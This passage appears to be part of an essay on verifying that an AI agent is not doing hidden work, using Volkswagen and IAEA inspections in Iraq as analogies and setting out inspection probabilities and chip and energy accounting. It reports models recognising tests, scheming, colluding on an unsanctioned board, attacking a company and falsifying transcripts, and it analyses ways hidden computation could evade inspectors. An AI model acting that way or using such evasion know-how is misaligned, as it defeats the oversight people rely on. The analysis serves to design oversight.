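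Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests, just as compliant cars would. Because both kinds of car were equally likely to pass, the likelihood ratio was one, and a thousand more laboratory tests would not have helped tell them apart. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015), from the convenience-store trade group NACS, reports that after the scandal the EPA told manufacturers it would no longer rely only on laboratory testing.

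Many AI models can already recognise a test without being programmed to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests (413) and which came from real use (333). They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. The models scored from 76% to 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

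Evidence from 2025 supported the same conclusion. Li and colleagues cite Needham and colleagues, who reported scores of up to 83% overall, and 95% for records of AI agents at work. Apollo Research found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Anthropic reported that a later model, Sonnet 4.5, mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% by the end.

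A model that can recognise tests does not necessarily cheat on them. Li and colleagues asked each model directly, so their scores do not show how often a model considers whether it is being tested without being prompted, or how it then acts. The scores also depend on the choice of records. Among records of real use, the model that wrote the record accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like the record seemed. The best evidence that awareness of being tested affects conduct comes from experiments that strengthened or weakened a model's internal representation of being tested. Li and colleagues cite several in which this changed behaviour relevant to safety.

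Officials can't rely on a model to say when it suspects a test either. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose internal workings are open to researchers. In each model, they found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished test questions from real users' messages, with scores above 70% at the best point in the model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no hint that the model suspected a test, and its internal score on a question barely predicted whether it would voice a suspicion. The pattern may partly reflect style, since a schoolbook maths problem looks unlike a real person's message. But it isn't only style, because three of the models became more likely to talk about being tested when the researchers artificially strengthened the pattern.

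Heidari and colleagues also cite a 2026 Anthropic document reporting that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model's alignment. The model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. A city that asks a vendor for test results should also ask how often the model recognised the tests.

### Correct and complete

Volkswagen's cars exceeded emissions limits on the road, where regulators could have tested them but didn't. An AI's hidden work may also happen somewhere that people don't know exists, a problem nuclear inspectors have long dealt with. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. A country's declaration of the material it has is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if nothing is missing.

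Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre twice a year and checked the reactors, fuel laboratory and store that Iraq had declared. Thorne, who led one of the later missions, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that these areas took up little more than a quarter of the site. The agency had the legal power to look beyond the declared places, but in practice its inspectors did not.

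After the war, the UN Security Council ordered inspections of the whole programme. Inspectors noticed that the site at Tarmiya, where Iraq said it made transformers, had needed far more electricity than that work required. Aerial photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha just after the first team had left. The discs were magnets for enriching uranium. The second team tracked the magnets to a military camp, where guards refused to let the inspectors in. When Iraq admitted them three days later, the magnets had gone. Three days after that, the team arrived unannounced at a different camp and photographed nearly a hundred lorries taking the equipment out through a back exit.

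Iraq then declared three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported. Years of inspections at the declared reactors had given almost no warning, since a country with a secret programme has good reason to keep its declared sites in order. A purchasing agent's slow record in the ledger has the same weakness, because it shows only that the declared part of the agent's conduct is correct.

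The agency spent several years revising its methods. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that countries can sign to give inspectors wider access. According to the IAEA, one aim of the revision was to let inspectors examine whether declarations were complete as well as correct. IAEA's *Strengthening measures* explains that the protocol allows them to collect environmental samples outside declared locations.

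Establishing that a country has declared all its nuclear material remains much harder. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 countries that had both the protocol and a full safeguards agreement. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. The European Union still put the number at 75 in 2026. The agency needs years of access and analysis before it can say that nothing is missing, and a country is not under suspicion merely because it lacks that conclusion.

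An incident in July 2026 showed that an AI company can be wrong about what its own systems are doing. OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could break into software and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined.

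Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and gave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The totals are more reliable than the finer details because they come from a copy of the board itself. The agents they were investigating were trying to cheat on a test that was impossible for many of them, not acting slowly to win trust, so the incident doesn't show that an AI would keep up a pretense of slowness in public for years. It does undermine two assumptions that a city might make when it adds up its evidence. The first is that watching five copies of an agent separately provides five independent observations, which is wrong if the copies are in contact. The second is that a transcript is good evidence, which is true only if the agent could not have altered it.

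### What inspections add

Inspectors who search for hidden work can produce much better evidence than officials who watch the visible kind. Return to the 20% chance of cheating, and suppose that each inspection has a 30% chance of finding the cheating if there is any. A cheater would get through ten inspections with a probability of 0.7^10, or about 2.8%. An honest agent always gets through. After ten clean inspections, the chance of cheating is:

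0.20 × 0.028 / (0.20 × 0.028 + 0.80 × 1) ≈ 0.007

After ten clean inspections, the chance of cheating is about 0.7%, compared with the 19% that officials reached by watching for a month. But this assumes that inspectors can go everywhere. If half the possible hiding places are closed to them, and a cheater is equally likely to have chosen either half, its chance of passing ten inspections is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.028, or about 51%. The chance of cheating then falls only to about 11%. The table shows the remaining chance of cheating after different numbers of clean inspections.

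| Hiding places open to inspectors | 1 inspection | 10 inspections | 30 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15% | 0.7% | Below 0.001% |
| 90% | 15% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Half | 18% | 11.4% | 11.1% |

With half the places closed, the twenty inspections after the tenth add almost nothing, so the city should spend that money on getting access to more places. The 11% estimate is too low if the agent knows which places are closed. A cheating agent would choose one of those, so the officials' estimate should stay at 20% however many inspections they paid for.

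These figures depend on each inspection being an independent chance to find the cheating. If the inspectors' method can find only 30% of hiding places and they use it every time, visits after the first add no information, and the chance of cheating stays at 15%. Inspections by different teams with different tools are closer to independent. The figures also depend on the hidden work staying in one place. If it moved at random between the open half and the closed half before each visit, every inspection would have a 15% chance of finding it, and ten clean ones would leave the chance of cheating at about 5%.

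The other assumption is that inspectors never raise a false alarm. If each visit has a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest agent, that agent has a 40% chance of being accused at least once in ten visits. A single alarm would then raise the chance that the agent is cheating from 20% to 60%. That is a good reason to inspect again more carefully, but a poor reason to shut down the city's purchasing.

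Inspections also have to be a surprise. Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors usually give a country at least 24 hours' notice, or at least two hours if they are already at the site, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021). That may be too little time to move a hundred lorries of magnets. But an AI with a speed ratio of 50 can do 100 hours of work in two hours and fifty days of work in a day, and it can delete a copy of itself much faster than anyone can load a lorry. Inspectors would therefore have to secure the hardware before announcing the visit. They should choose the place and time by a method the AI can't predict or influence, such as rolling dice.

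Inspections would be much less informative if the AI could recognise them. If it noticed four out of five beforehand and stopped its hidden work in time, each visit would have a 6% chance of finding anything instead of 30%. Ten clean inspections would then leave the chance of cheating at about 12%. The city can reduce this risk by watching real work instead of staging tests, and by using instruments the AI has no access to, such as a power meter on the utility's side of the connection. Officials can tell the AI that such checks exist, as long as they never reveal when or where, because an AI that can't tell which opportunities to cheat are real has to treat each one as a possible trap.

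An AI's willingness to accept all this is a better signal of honesty than slowness is. An honest agent that opens every server to surprise inspection loses some privacy and time. A dishonest agent loses these too and also risks everything it hoped to gain by cheating. Sending the signal is therefore worse for the dishonest agent, as Spence's argument requires.

### Accounts of chips and energy

Inspectors can search only the places they know about, but hidden computation needs chips and electricity, which leave traces elsewhere. The electricity at Tarmiya gave inspectors reason to doubt Iraq's story before they had found any magnets. At a data centre, inspectors would compare the chips delivered with the chips in the racks, and the energy used with the energy that the declared work needs. The size of any gap would put an upper limit on how much hidden computation the AI could be doing, though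 it would not show what the AI was doing.

The most detailed proposals for such accounts aim to stop the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would have governments track new chips from the few companies that make them. To find existing chips, governments would combine sales records, intelligence, power-use monitoring, challenge inspections and whistleblower reports. At least at first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips to check what was running on them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book arguing for a ban, would gather larger clusters of chips into a limited number of declared sites that inspectors could reach within 12 hours from an international airport.

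Under both proposals, a cluster with no more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips can stay outside the monitored sites. That limit makes sense if the danger is training a new frontier model, which takes thousands of chips, but running a copy of a finished model takes far fewer. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with about 600 billion parameters, and they draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly what a home charger for an electric car uses. A purchasing agent running on a cluster that size could plan how to mislead ten reviewers. A city worried about hidden planning would need a much lower threshold than a treaty against superintelligence does, and far more inspectors to enforce it.

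Measurement errors also leave room for hidden work. A 1% error in the energy account of a 100-megawatt data centre is one megawatt, enough to run about 1,400 H100s. The AI might also do its hidden thinking as part of a declared task, for example by using some of the computation for a permit review to plan something else. The chip and energy accounts would still balance. Inspectors could catch a false log by rerunning a random sample of the logged work and comparing the results, but this would not reveal a plan that the AI had worked out silently while producing the correct answer.

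These accounts become much weaker against a party that designs its own hardware. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that tracking new chips relies on a concentrated supply chain, and they warn that robust monitoring could become impossible if AI hardware spread more widely. If an AI designed a new kind of computer and had it built from ordinary parts, that computer would never appear in the sales records. The draft treaty counts any hardware that someone could adapt for AI, but a broad definition doesn't help inspectors recognise a type of machine they have never seen.

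Energy use is harder to avoid, because every practical computer uses power and gives off heat. But it is hard to know how much thought a given amount of energy can support. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If it performs 10^15 operations a second, which is one of several rough estimates, it is about 35 times as efficient as an H100. Physics allows far greater efficiency. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, whereas an H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each operation. Even if every operation had to erase 1,000 bits, better hardware could in principle do over 200,000 times as much work with the same electricity, so an estimate from energy use that assumed today's chips would miss nearly all of that work.

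Inspectors would do better to track what the AI needs to build anything, such as factories, refined materials and grid connections. They would have to start while people still run those factories, because they could not reconstruct a missing decade of deliveries later. They would also need continued access. Iraq opened its sites after losing a war and under Security Council deadlines, and it still hid equipment from inspectors. Nobody could put that kind of pressure on a superintelligence, so it would have to open its factories voluntarily. Doing so would be meaningful evidence of honesty, since a cheater would have more to lose from openness, but people would still need their own way to find any factory it had not disclosed.
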